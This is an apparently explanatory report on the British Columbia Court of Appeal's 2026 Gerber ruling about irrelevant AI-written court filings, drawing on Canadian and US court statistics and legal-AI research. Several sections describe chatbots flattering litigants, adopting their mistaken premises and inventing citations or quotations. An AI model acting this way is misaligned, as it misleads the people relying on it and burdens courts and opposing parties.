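# The British Columbia Court of Appeal's October 2026 warning about AI-generated court filings

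## The ruling and the court that gave it

On 7 October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal, the highest court in Canada's westernmost province, wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who use AI to generate submissions that are not relevant to their case. AI here means generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text on request. Griffin treated this as a matter of access to justice, which is people's practical ability to get a legal problem resolved fairly, including what it costs them and how long they wait. Everyone with a case shares judges' limited time, so hours spent on irrelevant material leave less time for other people.

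The ruling is *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, 2026 BCCA 399. The magazine *Canadian Lawyer* covered it the next day. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) describes a civil case in which a self-represented party told Griffin that he had relied on AI to prepare his submissions. Everything below about the ruling relies on Mach's report, which does not establish what the dispute was about, what order anyone asked Griffin to make, whether she sat alone or with other judges, or who won.

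Many earlier Canadian decisions about AI concern hallucinations, meaning false material that an AI tool presents as real, such as a nonexistent court decision. Others deal with how a lawyer or litigant behaved after the court caught the problem, which courts can penalise. Griffin wrote about the load on the whole justice system. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that Griffin's comments matched what she had heard from other judges. Alex Mok, a Vancouver litigator, shared the worry about court resources.

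### Where the Court of Appeal stands

The Court of Appeal ranks above the Supreme Court of British Columbia, despite the latter's name. The Supreme Court holds trials and hears applications. A party who loses there can appeal, which means asking the Court of Appeal to review the decision, typically on the ground that the decision-maker made an error. The Court of Appeal also hears appeals from the Provincial Court and from administrative tribunals, which are bodies outside the ordinary courts that decide disputes in a particular field.

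The Court of Appeal's decisions are usually final for people in British Columbia. Only the Supreme Court of Canada is above it, and few cases get that far. In most cases, a party needs a court's permission, called leave, to appeal there. According to the BC Court of Appeal's *Annual Report 2025*, the Supreme Court of Canada granted leave in 5 of the 43 British Columbia applications it considered that year.

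The Court of Appeal has one chief justice, 14 other full-time judges and usually five to eight part-time ones. Griffin became a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia in 2008, joined the Court of Appeal in 2018 and became a supernumerary (roughly half-time) judge in December 2024. She also chairs the court's Technology Committee, which in 2025 was following the growth of AI-written case summaries and of AI research tools that draw on the court's decisions. A second committee, on which she sits with judges of the Supreme Court, took part in a pilot of automated transcription and reported that it "remains concerned about professional and ethical issues" around AI tools. Griffin has therefore had more to do with the subject than a judge who encounters it only in litigants' written arguments. Her remarks are still observations from the bench, and she gave no figures.

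At least three justices hear an appeal, sitting as what the court calls a division. Very occasionally there are five, as in a single civil appeal in 2025. Before an appeal gets to that point, though, the parties often need a decision on something smaller, and for that they go to chambers, where one justice hears applications. The court recorded 1,088 chambers applications in 2025, a third more than the 818 of 2024 but well below the 1,426 of 2019. (It counts each application separately, even when one hearing deals with several.)

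The BC Court of Appeal's *Recently Released Judgments* (2026), a web page of the court's own summaries, gives a fair idea of the kinds of cases it hears. In November 2026 the court gave one litigant leave to appeal a ruling about costs, the money a court orders one party to pay towards another's legal expenses. She also needed an extension of time because she had missed the deadline. The court refused to take another litigant's appeal off the inactive list, where it had been placed after a long delay. It ordered a man who had lost a wrongful dismissal claim to post security for costs within 30 days, which is a deposit in case he loses again and owes the other side money.

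Many appeals end at this preliminary stage. The BC Court of Appeal closed 756 civil appeals in 2025 and allowed or dismissed 279 of them after considering the appeal itself. The other 477 ended in chambers or because the appellant (the party bringing the appeal) gave up. The court does not publish separate figures for those two outcomes.

*Perry v. General Motors of Canada* (2026), a BC Court of Appeal case with no known link to AI, shows how chambers works for someone without a lawyer. R. Perry appeared in person before Justice Lauri Ann Fenlon, who was sitting alone, and asked for leave to appeal an order to post security for costs in the court below. The record lists three lawyers on the other side, for General Motors and a car dealership. Fenlon heard the application on 12 March 2026 and gave her reasons orally the same day.

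A litigant who loses in chambers can ask the court to vary the single justice's order, but the court granted only two of the 23 such reviews in civil matters in 2025. In late November the court refused to let Perry continue an application to vary a single justice's order refusing leave. Perry needed permission to continue because Perry had earlier been declared a vexatious litigant, a person who has abused court process and needs the court's consent to start or continue proceedings.

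### People who go to court without a lawyer

The party in *Gerber* who had used AI was a self-represented litigant, a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer. American sources call such people "pro se" and English ones "litigants in person". Courts expect them to follow the same rules, deadlines and procedures as lawyers. Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, notes that many represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer. The federal government observed in 2016 that their numbers had been rising for two decades, long before chatbots could draft court filings.

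Many litigants represent themselves. The woman in *Ahluwalia v. Ahluwalia*, one of the best-known Supreme Court of Canada rulings of 2026, had represented herself for much of her legal fight with the husband she accused of domestic abuse. The table's figure for family cases comes from Statistics Canada, which published it in March 2026, and the figure for leave applications comes from the Supreme Court of Canada. Mach cites both.

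| Measure | Self-represented share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian family law cases active in 2024 and 2025, at least one party without a lawyer at some point | 65% | Mach |
| Applications for leave to the Supreme Court of Canada, 2025, from self-represented litigants | 37% | Mach |
| New civil appeals in British Columbia, 2025, at least one party without a lawyer | 39% (301 of 766) | BC Court of Appeal |
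| New family appeals in British Columbia, 2025, same measure | 58% (84 of 146) | BC Court of Appeal |
| New criminal appeals in British Columbia, 2025, same measure | 24% (46 of 191) | BC Court of Appeal |

These figures are not directly comparable. The 65% includes any family case in which one side lacked a lawyer at some point, even briefly, so it will be higher than a count taken on the day someone files an appeal. It also covers only family law, where going without a lawyer seems to be especially common. In the Court of Appeal, too, the family share is well above the civil one. The 65% figure therefore overstates the rate for Canadian courts in general, probably by a lot.

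The figures most relevant to *Gerber* are the court's own for civil appeals. Self-represented parties appeared in 22% of new civil appeals in 2022, 31% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Appeals with at least one self-represented party rose from 226 in 2024 to 301 in 2025, which accounted for nearly two thirds of that year's increase of 118 civil appeals. Starting the comparison in 2022 somewhat exaggerates the rise, because the share was around 30% from 2016 to 2019 before it dropped. The court gives no cause for the rise, and it warns that its case management system is decades old and that its data are better for following trends than for exact measurement.

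In 95% of the 2025 civil appeals with a self-represented party, the appellant was self-represented. The respondent was self-represented in 16%, and both were in 11%. The typical case therefore starts with someone who has already lost once and thinks the first judge was wrong. The respondent, who won in the lower court, has to answer whatever the appellant files.

Little free legal help is available. In 2025 the court referred 329 self-represented litigants to Access Pro Bono, an organisation of volunteer lawyers. Ninety-nine received some service, including 25 who got a lawyer to represent them before the court. Nearly everyone else who doesn't use a chatbot has to rely on the court's website and their own reading.

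### Griffin's reasoning

"Judges are a limited human resource," Griffin wrote at the start of her argument. She said they have to organise their time to best serve the broader public, whose disputes they decide on established legal principles and evidence.

The court's statistics partly support the premise. New appeals of all kinds rose from 788 in 2024 to 957 in 2025. Pending cases per full-time judge, with two half-time judges counted as one, rose from 45.4 to 56.4. That is a steep rise for one year, but the figure was slightly higher from 2020 to 2022. In 2025 the court also released 97% of its reserved judgments (the ones judges write up after the hearing) within the six-month guideline, up from 84% the year before. Judges were short of time in 2025, as they generally are, but the statistics do not show that AI has overwhelmed the court, and they do not record AI use.

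Griffin moves from scarcity to her best-known sentence, about an unlimited audience. A litigant's audience is the attention a judge gives to reading, hearing and answering what the litigant has to say. Griffin objects to that attention having no upper limit, and does not suggest that anyone should go without it. The issue presumably arises now because there is no longer much limit on how much text litigants can produce. Shirley Smiley, legal counsel at the Court of Appeal and a member of the committee Griffin chairs, had made that connection two months earlier, when she wrote to Mach that AI lets litigants produce more material, faster and at little or no expense. She added that they may file more applications, or ask the court to revisit earlier decisions, "even with very little chance of success". In her view this burdens the court and the opposing party without improving outcomes. Smiley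 and Griffin work in the same building and on the same committee, so their agreement is better evidence of a settled concern inside the court than of two independent findings.

Griffin's most contestable point is that judges "will not always have time to explain at length" what is wrong with a meritless argument that came out of an AI tool. The BC Court of Appeal itself lists giving reasons in public among the ways judges answer for their work. A person who spends weeks building an argument with a chatbot and gets two sentences back may well conclude that nobody read the argument.

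A judge can reasonably decline to answer every point in full. Refuting a bad legal argument properly takes much longer than generating one, and a judge who felt obliged to answer everything would let the length of filings determine how the court spends its time. Griffin also says only that judges will not *always* have time to explain *at length*, which leaves room for short reasons, and for long ones where the point deserves them. Brief reasons are probably already common in chambers, where the court gave oral reasons in 590 applications in 2025 and reserved written ones in 54. Some oral reasons run long, but a justice who delivers them on the day of the hearing is unlikely to work through every case on a list of forty.

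Griffin ends by saying that judges have to concentrate on the issues that are "truly legally relevant in a particular case". This is an old requirement that applies equally to lawyers. An argument unrelated to the legal question fails whether a chatbot, a law firm or anyone else wrote it. On Griffin's account, AI changes how much material a judge has to assess for relevance, but not the test itself.

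The passage is unusual in its appeal to access to justice. People mostly use that phrase when talking about those who cannot afford a lawyer, for whom a free tool that drafts legal documents looks like a gain. Griffin applies it to everyone else waiting for a judge. Both uses are legitimate, and they conflict only if irrelevant AI-written material takes up a noticeable share of judges' time. Griffin assumes that it does, or soon will.

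### What she says the filings look like

Griffin describes several things that arrive at the courthouse. A filing here means any document a party gives the court, such as a claim, an application or a written argument.

- Hallucinated material, such as fake cases.
- Long lists of case citations, which many AI tools tend to generate and which may be irrelevant. The cases can be perfectly real.
- Pleadings (the documents that set out a claim or a defence) and submissions that are "unduly lengthy and verbose", full of legal-sounding language with no footing in established legal principles, and in the end incomprehensible. These, she wrote, do "nothing to advance a party's legal case".
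- An increasingly aggressive tone.

Griffin attributes hallucinations and long citation lists to the AI tools themselves. She is less sure about the incomprehensible filings, but she has noticed a growing number of them and suspects that at least some are AI-generated. She also attributes the aggression to growing AI use, though Mach reports no evidence for the link beyond Griffin's own experience.

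Caution is sensible here because a judge usually cannot tell whether a filing was written with AI. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Superior Court of Quebec, said in an interview for Mach's August article that there is currently no way to confirm that someone used AI to prepare a filing, and she called her own court's observations "necessarily impressionistic". Some courts require parties to disclose AI use, but many litigants ignore the requirement or do not realise that the tool they used counts as AI. People also wrote rambling, furious court documents long before ChatGPT, so a judge who treats verbosity as a sign of AI will misidentify some filings that people wrote unaided.

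The party in *Gerber* said he had used AI, so that is not in doubt. But according to Mach, the ruling does not identify any specific AI-generated error in the parties' submissions, such as an invented case or a misattributed quotation. Citing *Gerber* as another fake-citation case would therefore be a mistake.

The ruling's sentence about an unlimited audience covers litigants who relied on AI to generate submissions "that are not relevant". It does not cover someone who uses a chatbot to organise a sound argument and checks the result, so the ruling is not a general objection to AI in court documents. Some litigants do seem to use AI this way. Paquette said that many filings by self-represented litigants have become clearer and better organised since AI tools became widely available, and that this is "not a trivial benefit" for them or for judges. She also sees more fake citations and longer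 documents, so her experience partly matches Griffin's but is somewhat more mixed.

### How much weight the remarks carry

Lower courts in British Columbia must follow the reasoning the Court of Appeal needed to reach its result. Anything else in a judgment is obiter and does not bind later courts. In *R v Henry* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that obiter analysis plainly intended as guidance should carry real authority, while commentary and examples may persuade a later judge but are not binding.

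Most of what Griffin wrote about AI looks like obiter. A judge can find an argument irrelevant without finding that filings across the court system have become longer, angrier or harder to understand, and removing those general observations from the judgment would not change who won. The remark about not explaining at length is harder to classify. It could be Griffin's reason for passing quickly over some of the self-represented party's points, which would make it part of how she handled the case and an example a later judge could follow, or it could be general advice to litigants, which would make it commentary. It is unclear from Mach's report which she meant. The ruling's authority also depends on how many justices sat, because a decision by one justice in chambers carries less authority within the court than a decision by a division of three.

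The passages Mach quotes contain no page limit, no duty to disclose AI use and no penalty. A judge in Vancouver who wants to cut short a baseless AI-written argument can quote Griffin in support, but needs another source of authority to strike out the document or penalize its author.

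## How AI tools produce long, irrelevant and combative filings

Griffin described fake and irrelevant citations, long and sometimes incomprehensible submissions, and an angrier tone. A chatbot could contribute to each of these at a different stage between the grievance and the filing. Suppose someone has lost a dispute with a building contractor, has no lawyer and wants to appeal. None of the research below followed a real litigant from start to finish. Most of it tests AI models in controlled conditions, so the link between a model's behaviour and real court filings is usually an inference.

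### The request and the first draft

The litigant begins by giving the chatbot their own version of events, for example that the judge ignored their evidence, and asks it to write an appeal. A good lawyer would first ask for the documents and find out whether the judge ignored the evidence or considered it but believed the other side. Appeal courts rarely reweigh evidence, so this difference could determine whether the litigant has grounds for appeal.

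*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models by having them interview simulated clients, based on 461 Chinese and American court cases, and write a legal memo. The researchers gave each client only its own side of the case and kept the court's findings for marking. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 on legal reasoning. Models often recorded the client's story faithfully but never tested it. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 95% of the facts and made only claims that the conversation supported, yet its memo addressed none of the legal points on the marking scheme. It had adopted the client's theory of underpaid wages without first asking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. A court filing written this way would accurately report what the litigant believes but would not address the legal issues in the case.

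*DLawBench* does not cover Canadian law, but this failure does not appear specific to any country. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) similarly argues that, for self-represented users, the most likely bad outcome is a model accepting a mistaken legal premise and building on it, a prediction the paper did not measure. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measured a related effect outside law. Six models mostly agreed more with a position when the question leaned towards it, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

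What the litigant asks for also matters. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) asked models about the same contested topics in several ways. Every model would argue either side when asked to advocate. When the user wanted advice on a real decision, the models followed the user's stated preference less. If that carries over to law, the same chatbot could respond quite differently to "should I appeal?" and "write my appeal", and a person who has already decided to appeal will probably type the second.

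A language model can draft a filing in seconds, and the result looks right. The model writes by producing words that are likely to follow the ones before, and legal documents are so formulaic that it easily reproduces their structure and vocabulary. It can write a sentence whether or not the law supports it, although tools that search the web or a legal database can catch some mistakes. Justice Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice told Mach that "the format gap has closed". He said affidavits and applications from self-represented litigants now look the way they should, but the litigants have the same command of their cases as before, "or lack thereof". This gap between form and substance probably best explains why filings contain legal language with no basis in legal principles.

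### Adding authorities

The litigant then asks the AI tool for case law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive versions of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations. GPT-3.5 invented about a quarter of its citations. That rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer versions also put more citations in each document and cited less familiar cases, which take longer to check.

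Low error rates add up in a long document. If errors occurred independently, a filing with 30 citations would contain at least one fake about 31% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 87% of the time at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in some documents, so the true figures would be lower. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may also do better.

Chen (2026) tested 21 models without search tools in *LegalCiteBench* and got far worse results. Asked to supply the right authority, even the best model scored below 7 out of 100. The two studies are compatible because Liu and colleagues let the model choose its cases and checked only whether each one existed under the name given, while Chen asked for a particular case. Together, they suggest that a model working from memory can usually name a real case but seldom the correct one, which is how a litigant ends up with a long list of genuine but irrelevant citations.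 Search helps, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial research tools connected to legal databases still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

There is also some evidence from real filings. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared United States complaints filed by people without lawyers. Those whose wording suggested AI drafting contained more citations than the others, and courts dismissed them more often.

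### Making it longer

A litigant who writes without help eventually gets tired, but one using a chatbot can ask for a stronger version, then for anything they have missed, then for a reply to each point the other side might raise, and paste in all of it. Each extra page takes the writer almost no effort but still takes the reader just as long to read. Someone without legal training also has trouble telling which paragraphs to cut, so the safe choice is to keep them all. This account of repeated expansion is an inference, and confirming it would require litigants' chat histories.

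The tools themselves may tend to produce long text. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and those people (or the software standing in for them) tend to prefer the longer answer even when it is no more helpful. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured excess length by giving 76 models 304 requests that needed only a very short answer, such as the capital of Australia. The typical excess differed about tenfold between models, so the litigant's choice of chatbot matters a good deal. These requests were very different from a request for a legal argument, though, and the ease of generating text probably explains more of the length of court filings than this tendency does.

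Courts quite consistently report longer submissions. Paquette, the Quebec chief justice, told Mach that the filings she sees are longer because drafting them takes little effort. She decides whether vexatious litigants may start new cases in her court, and over the past year their applications for permission became "noticeably longer and more sophisticated". *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that some letters people sent to Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages.

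### Certainty and anger

By now the litigant has spent days with a fluent assistant that has helped with every argument. Hinkley told Mach that self-represented litigants have become harder to talk out of bad arguments since AI tools spread. He speculated that the reason was the chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

Research outside the courts gives his guess some support. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In an experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a chatbot that flattered them or one adjusted not to. The flattered group rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better. The flattering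 chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which a litigant needs to hear when preparing for court.

Those were fairly mild personal disputes, and the chatbots date from 2025 or earlier. *Advising or Convincing?*, published in November 2026, also suggests that the models don't simply flatter users, because they gave the user's preference less weight when asked for advice. But a litigant who only asks for advocacy would not benefit much from that. AI use therefore seems likely to make litigants less willing to change their positions, though this hasn't been proven.

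The evidence for a link to an aggressive tone is weaker, because none of these studies measured the tone of court documents. Amy Salyzyn, the Ottawa law professor, told Mach that some judges and tribunal members were seeing more combative people. This matches Griffin's impression but comes from the same kind of source. Flattery could make a litigant angrier at the other side, but the litigant could also have asked for something forceful, or have already been angry and used the tool to write faster.

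### Errors other than invented cases

Before filing, a careful litigant checks the citations. Anyone in Canada can do this on CanLII, a free database of court decisions. But of the five types of citation error that Liu and colleagues identified, three can remain after a search confirms that the case exists: the wrong page number, a false quotation, and a real case cited for something it does not support. For that reason, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether an authority supports the claim attached to it, in the relevant place and at the relevant date.

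Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who co-founded Courtready, a company that makes tools for Canadian litigants, keeps a database of Canadian decisions that flag AI misuse. By June 2026 it held more than 166 decisions about fake cases. In a column that summer, Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases*, he set out 28 more in which a court or tribunal had flagged something else. He sorted them into three groups:

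- **Legal propositions with no source.** A self-represented litigant in a British Columbia condominium dispute relied on six sections of the Strata Property Act. The sections exist, but none contained what he claimed.
- **Fake quotations from real cases.** One party quoted paragraph 150 of a decision that has 124 paragraphs.
- **AI output offered as evidence.** A person in a dispute with a veterinary clinic asked a chatbot how to tell that a horse needs dental work, had it summarise the clinic's records, and submitted the answers as proof. In Quebec, a worker filed a large body of AI-generated research to show that his job had caused a shoulder injury. The labour tribunal dismissed all of it.

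Self-represented litigants were involved in 25 of the 28 decisions, and 20 came from tribunals, where procedure is looser than in court. Almost none led to anything more serious than a warning, and the highest costs award was $910.

These numbers are best read as a minimum, since a decision enters the database only if someone noticed the problem and the adjudicator wrote about it. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a public tracker with the same limitation, which lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Both counts are also hard to use in support of Griffin, because they record material that someone can show to be false or improper. A 60-page argument full of real but irrelevant cases contains no such error, so the filings that worry her most could become more common without raising either count.

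### Seven invented quotations

A lawyer was responsible for one of the 28. Myers (2026), in *Kapahi Real Estate v Elite Real Estate Club*, 2026 ONSC 1438, examined a factum, or written legal argument. Every case in it was real and correctly cited, but seven paragraphs contained quotations that were not in those cases.

In January 2026, Justice Myers of the Ontario Superior Court refused the respondents' request to change another judge's order against them. When the winning side claimed its costs, it pointed to apparent AI hallucinations in the factum that the respondents' lawyer had filed in reply. Myers looked up the factum's seven quotations. One was a passage on arbitration supposedly written by Justice Rothstein in *Sattva*, a leading Supreme Court of Canada decision on contracts. "Nothing like this quotation appears in the case," Myers wrote. For two others, the lawyer had named the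 wrong judge as the author of the decision. None of the seven had a paragraph number, which lawyers normally give so that readers can find the words.

Myers asked the lawyer whether he had used AI, and why the factum lacked a certificate that Ontario's rules require. The lawyer replied that he had not used AI. He blamed the errors on misreading and carelessness, and identified five inaccurate paragraphs, two fewer than Myers had found. Myers could not see how misreading a case could produce a quotation that was not in it, seven times. He called AI the most obvious explanation and suggested that the lawyer could have checked that each case existed without opening it to look for the quotation. But he made no finding that the lawyer had used AI, because he had not heard full argument on the point. In his view, either the lawyer had used AI and was being untruthful about it, or he had made up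 the quotations himself. Myers could not examine computer records to find out which, so he referred the decision to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers.

The respondents had meanwhile agreed to pay $32,747.40 in costs. That sum covered the whole failed motion, which is presumably why Slaw gives $910 as the highest award in a set that includes *Kapahi*.

*Kapahi* shows that professional training does not always prevent fake quotations, whatever produced them in this case, and that AI use is hard to prove. Myers had seven fabricated passages and a lawyer he could question, and he still could not say where the passages came from. Griffin, relying on length and style, has much less evidence.

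### Agentic flooding

So far, a person has copied out and filed each draft, but some lawyers worry about software doing that too. An AI agent can carry out a series of steps with some independence, such as finding a form, filling it in and sending it. In November 2026, Law360 Canada's *AI-powered divorce*, by Russell Alexander, warned that "agentic flooding" could come to Ontario family law, with one spouse sending the other so many automated legal demands that the legal fees become unbearable.

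Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" somewhat differently, to mean a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and large enough to strain the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, so a self-represented litigant who pastes in a chatbot's text can be part of a flood. They searched 12 countries, not including Canada, and found 84 likely cases, 19 of them in justice and legal services. In nearly all of them, people used AI to write the text and did the rest by hand. More independent use of agents was "not yet evident".

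They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the surge to AI, and they do not claim to have proved that AI caused any of the surges. They looked only at pressure on public bodies, so they would have missed a campaign against an ex-spouse or a business rival. The closest evidence on such campaigns comes from Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, which reports that some claimants use cheap AI tools to produce large volumes of citation-heavy filings with no sound basis, raising defence costs and the pressure to settle. A firm that defends companies has an interest in describing claims this way, and its account still describes people using AI tools.

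There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent bombarding an opponent in a lawsuit with demands. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a campaign no longer looks technically difficult, and the first ones could easily go unrecorded since most letters between parties never reach a court file.

### The same complaints before chatbots

The best-known Canadian account of long, hostile and legally meaningless filings is *Meads v Meads*, 2012 ABQB 571, an Alberta divorce decision issued ten years before ChatGPT was released. The husband had filed material of this kind, and Associate Chief Justice John Rooke used the case to write a guide, more than 700 paragraphs long, to what he called "organized pseudolegal commercial arguments". People who used these arguments claimed, for example, that a court had no authority over them without their consent, or that each person has a second legal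 self that carries all the debts. Many had bought the scripts from promoters whom Rooke called gurus.

The 2012 documents, like Griffin's, used legal vocabulary without regard to legal principle. In some cases, an incomprehensible filing may even be less likely to involve AI, because chatbots write clear sentences, and Paquette and Hinkley both found that filings had become better organised. The typical AI failure is probably a document in which each paragraph reads well but the whole has no bearing on the case. A judge could fairly call that incomprehensible too, but it differs from a page of capital letters and invented status claims.

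When the same odd phrases and theories turn up in unrelated cases, they suggest copied pseudolegal scripts, and many can be traced to documents from before 2022. Fabricated citations and quotations suggest AI use, though not conclusively, since Liu and colleagues note that made-up citations existed before language models but were rare. Filing dates are more useful evidence than style. Cohen-Sasson set the threshold for flagging a complaint as AI-like by looking at complaints filed before ChatGPT, which allows for people who always wrote that way. The BC Court of Appeal could do something similar by comparing the length, number of citations and tone of self-represented litigants' arguments from, say, 2019 and 2026.

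Comparing the same people before and after they began using AI tools would be even better. Paquette's remark about vexatious litigants comes close, because these people already had a record of meritless filings and she saw the length and polish of their applications change. Her remark suggests that the two explanations often overlap. Someone who already believes that the court has no authority over them can now ask a chatbot to argue the point at any length, in the format the court prefers.

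## Whether AI has increased filings by people without lawyers

The Canadian evidence is mostly people's accounts, which point more clearly to longer filings than to more cases. In August 2025, Ottawa law professor Amy Salyzyn wrote in Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* that she had not heard of new claims overwhelming any court or tribunal, though some might have had smaller increases that few people reported. In October 2026, she told Mach that some judges and tribunal members say AI is causing "a significant new burden on their workload".

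Salyzyn's two accounts are compatible because in 2025 she wrote about the number of new cases, and in 2026 about the work each case brings, such as reading very long material and dealing with combative litigants. Even in 2025 she understood that some tribunals with relaxed page limits were getting much longer submissions. She gave no figures either time, and she thinks the burden may differ from court to court.

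### What courts told *Canadian Lawyer*

The magazine put the question to 51 courts in April 2026, and 21 responded, some by pointing to rules already on their websites (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Lawyer survey*). In a detailed answer, the BC Court of Appeal's spokesperson said that the AI-prepared submissions the court receives tend to be longer and harder to authenticate, and raised the concern that AI could make it easier for litigants to abuse court processes by filing prolifically. The Supreme Court of British Columbia and the Provincial Court, where most of the province's cases begin, did not take part.

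Several courts told the magazine that more self-represented litigants seemed to be using AI. Mach concluded in August that there was too little data to say how many. Chief Justice Paquette of Quebec told her that AI multiplies "by 10" the time vexatious litigants can take up and the pressure they can put on the system, though the number seems to be figurative.

The closest thing to a Canadian measurement of AI use by people without lawyers is an online intake survey by the National Self-Represented Litigants Project, which supports them. The project added questions about AI in April 2024, and by June 2026, 51.4% of respondents had reported using AI tools for their cases. Its executive director, Jennifer Leitch, described a slow, steady rise and said she would have expected something more explosive. She also suspects under-reporting, because some respondents seem unsure what counts as AI.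 Respondents sought help online, so they may use AI more than other litigants do. The survey also cannot show whether any of them would have stayed out of court without a chatbot.

### Filing counts in British Columbia

The BC Court of Appeal's statistics show that new civil appeals involving at least one self-represented litigant rose 59%, from 189 in 2019 to 301 in 2025. Appeals in which everyone had a lawyer rose from 444 to 465 over the same period, so most of the growth came from cases with a self-represented party.

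Criminal appeals do not follow this pattern. Forty-six of them involved a self-represented litigant in 2025, well below the 75 of 2017.

Applications for leave to appeal may be a better measure of the quality of filings. In 2025 the court heard 68 civil leave applications, up from 41 the year before, and granted 16 of them, down from 21. The success rate was 24%, compared with at least 43% in each of the previous nine years. An influx of weak applications would produce this result, but so might a change of judges, and 12 of the court's 14 full-time judges had been in their posts for two years or less. The court does not report how many of the 68 applicants lacked a lawyer or how many used AI.

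The share of leave applications filed by people without lawyers also rose at the Supreme Court of Canada, from 31% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC’s 2025 Year in Review shows slightly more self-represented litigant filings*.

There is little sign of a flood in British Columbia's main trial court. Alex Mok, the Vancouver litigator, told Mach that there are not enough judges to hear each day's chambers applications, but he blamed several factors and named AI only as a possible one. In 2025 that court in fact bumped fewer trials and long chambers applications than in 2024, as CBABC's *BC Superior Courts Release 2025 Annual Reports* (2026) notes. (To bump a hearing is to postpone it for lack of a judge.)

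None of these counts includes AI use. For an attempt to connect the two, one has to look at the United States.

### Cohen-Sasson's count of American filings

Cohen-Sasson analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in United States federal courts from October 2007 to September 2025. He excluded prisoners' petitions and counted a case as self-represented if the plaintiff had no lawyer. He divided the period at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

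Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, their share was 22.30%. They filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before the release and 6,423 after, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell from 31,654 to 30,637.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the numbers were already rising, so Cohen-Sasson used an interrupted time series. This method fits a line to the quarters before the event, extends it past the event, and measures how far later quarters depart from it. The departure can be a sudden jump, a change of slope, or both.

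He found that the self-represented share rose by about 3 percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release, up from 0.08 points a year before it. There was no statistically significant jump at the release itself, but by the end of the period the share was roughly eight points above the old trend. Allowing for the pandemic made almost no difference to these results.

A gradual change in the trend fits a technology that people adopt over several years, since few litigants were drafting complaints with ChatGPT in December 2022. But it is harder to attribute to AI than a sudden jump would be, because anything else that built up between 2023 and 2025 would have changed the trend in much the same way.

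The change varied by type of case. The self-represented share rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases and from 11% to 20% in a mixed category of claims under other federal statutes. It barely changed in intellectual property cases and fell in social security and immigration cases.

### Signs of AI in the complaints

Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI writing in 12,842 complaints (the documents that start American lawsuits) filed by self-represented plaintiffs between fiscal 2018 and 2025, in the two categories with the biggest increases. He could not know who had used AI, so he scored each complaint on three features that researchers associate with AI writing: sentences of fairly uniform length, frequent use of words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged a complaint if it ranked high enough on the three combined.

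A few complaints from before ChatGPT also crossed the threshold, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share as a rough false-alarm rate. After ChatGPT, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and by 4.3 points among complaints on a standard court form, which leaves less room for AI prose.

The 13.9% estimate covers only visible AI drafting and misses people who used a chatbot for research or rewrote its draft, so actual AI use is probably higher. One of Cohen-Sasson's checks is fairly persuasive. All three features appeared together in 2% of complaints before ChatGPT and 8% after, and separate drifts in writing style would not easily produce so large a rise. His finding that the flagged share closely tracked the number of ChatGPT users is weaker evidence, because almost any two things that rose steadily from 2023 to 2025 would track each other.

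He compared flagged and unflagged complaints from the period after ChatGPT, using only those that people had written freely:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, among finished cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |

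In this sample, people whose complaints look AI-written are less likely than others to have sued before. This suggests that the increase does not come mainly from a small group of habitual litigants, although Paquette's vexatious litigants do exist. Some people counted as first-time filers may have sued before, because the sample would miss an earlier case in a state court or in another category.

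The dismissal gap does not prove that AI makes a case worse. Cohen-Sasson did not adjust it for other differences between the groups, and inexperienced plaintiffs may lose more often whether or not they use AI. He also had to leave out pending cases, which are numerous among recent filings. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he suggests that the work of writing a complaint used to put off people with weak claims, and that a lawyer might have warned them, whereas a chatbot makes the writing easier and tends to agree with them. That is plausible, but his data cannot show whether this or something else explains the gap.

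### Two other American studies

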